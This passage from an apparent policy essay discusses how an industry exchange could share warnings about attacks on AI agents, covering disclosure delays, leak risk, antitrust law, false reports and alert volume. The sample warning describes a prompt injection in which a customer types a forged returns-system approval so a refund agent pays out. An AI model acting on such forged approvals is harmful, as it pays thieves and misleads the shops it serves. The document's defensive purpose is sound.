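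Another option is to delay publishing the full text of an attack. Researchers who find a software flaw often give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. But an attack on an agent may spread within hours, so operators need a description and a signature immediately, even if the full text comes later.

Restricting who receives a warning also helps, but only if the group is small. If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the text, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 10 recipients and 92% with 500.

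A reasonable compromise would be to give every operator at risk the description and signature immediately, but the full text only to the model provider, the maker of any affected tool and the exchange. The exchange could then run the attack on a member's test copy and report how often it worked, so members would get most of the benefit of the text without holding it. After the repair, the exchange could release the text more widely for future tests, unless similar agents were still vulnerable.

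### Why companies might stay silent

A shop that admits its refund agent paid a thief may lose customers and attract more thieves. Confidential reporting reduces this risk because the exchange can remove the shop's name before sending the warning. The exchange should keep the name in its own records so it can tell whether two reports came from the same victim. The Frontier Model Forum warns against systems in which voluntarily sharing information triggers a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less.

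Most warnings don't need personal data, because the technique, the affected software and the recommended repair contain no information about customers. Details of the account that received the money are more sensitive, because the thief may have hijacked that account from its owner. The exchange could leave those details out of the general warning and send them only to the payment network, which can investigate the account.

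Companies also worry about competition law, which restricts cooperation between rivals. The main danger is that they share information about prices or agree to refuse the same customers. In 2014, the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning exchange can reduce the risk further by excluding commercial information and letting each member decide how to respond.

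Legal protection in the United States is uncertain, though. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from liability for some kinds of sharing, is due to expire on 11 December 2026. A new federal council for infrastructure companies also lacks the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

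False reports are a more serious problem for agents than for burglary victims, because software may act on them automatically. A seller could report a rival's honest shop as a scam, causing thousands of purchasing agents to avoid it. Srivastava proposes a signed fraud marker that links an accusation to its author and to a record of the evidence. A signature makes the author accountable and shows whether the evidence was changed later, but it can't prove that the evidence was true.

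The exchange should therefore try to reproduce an attack before it tells anyone to block a seller. If it can't, it could ask for a second report from a member unconnected to the first and meanwhile recommend only a mild measure, such as human approval for large orders. The accused seller needs a quick way to appeal. Warnings should also go to the operator's staff and security software, not straight into an agent's memory, where a false warning could act as a prompt injection.

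Even accurate warnings become a nuisance if there are too many. If 1,000 operators each report one attack a week and everyone receives every report, each operator gets about 143 a day. If each report goes only to the 5% of operators with similar agents, each gets about seven a day. An exchange can also combine reports of the same attack family and drop reports of attacks that no longer work on current models.

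### A sample warning

Suppose a customer sends a shop's AI agent a chat message that imitates an approval from the shop's returns system, and the agent pays a refund. The shop reports the attack to an exchange, which reproduces it. The table shows a possible warning, with invented product names.

| Part of the warning | Contents |
|---|---|
| Issued | 7 December 2026, 15:00 UTC, three hours after the first known loss |
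| Evidence | One confirmed theft; the attack worked in 11 of 20 attempts on a test copy |
| Agents at risk | Refund agents that run Model A with version 4 of the RefundDesk tool; other combinations untested |
| Technique | The customer types a false approval in the style of the returns system, then asks the agent to finish the refund |
| Immediate action | Send refunds above $20 to a person, and check every approval in the returns system itself |
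| Signature | A sample of scrambled strings for security software; review any match before refusing the customer |
| Full text | Held by the exchange, which will run it on a member's test copy on request |
| Please report | Any matches, including failed attempts and honest customers |
| Recipients | Operators of the agents at risk, Model A's provider and RefundDesk's maker; the payment network also receives the account details |
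| Expiry | 21 December 2026, 15:00 UTC, or two weeks after the latest confirmed attempt, whichever is later |
| Corrections | A named person at the exchange, with a reply within one working day |

The two-week expiry is based on burglary research and may be wrong for agents. In all ten areas that Johnson and colleagues studied, the added risk to homes near a burglary lasted at least two weeks. An operator can lift the $20 limit sooner if it has repaired its agent and the exchange's replays no longer work. If members' reports show that nearly all further attempts come within three days, the exchange should shorten the period for similar attacks. If attempts continue for months, it should keep the signature active but replace the emergency limit with a permanent repair.
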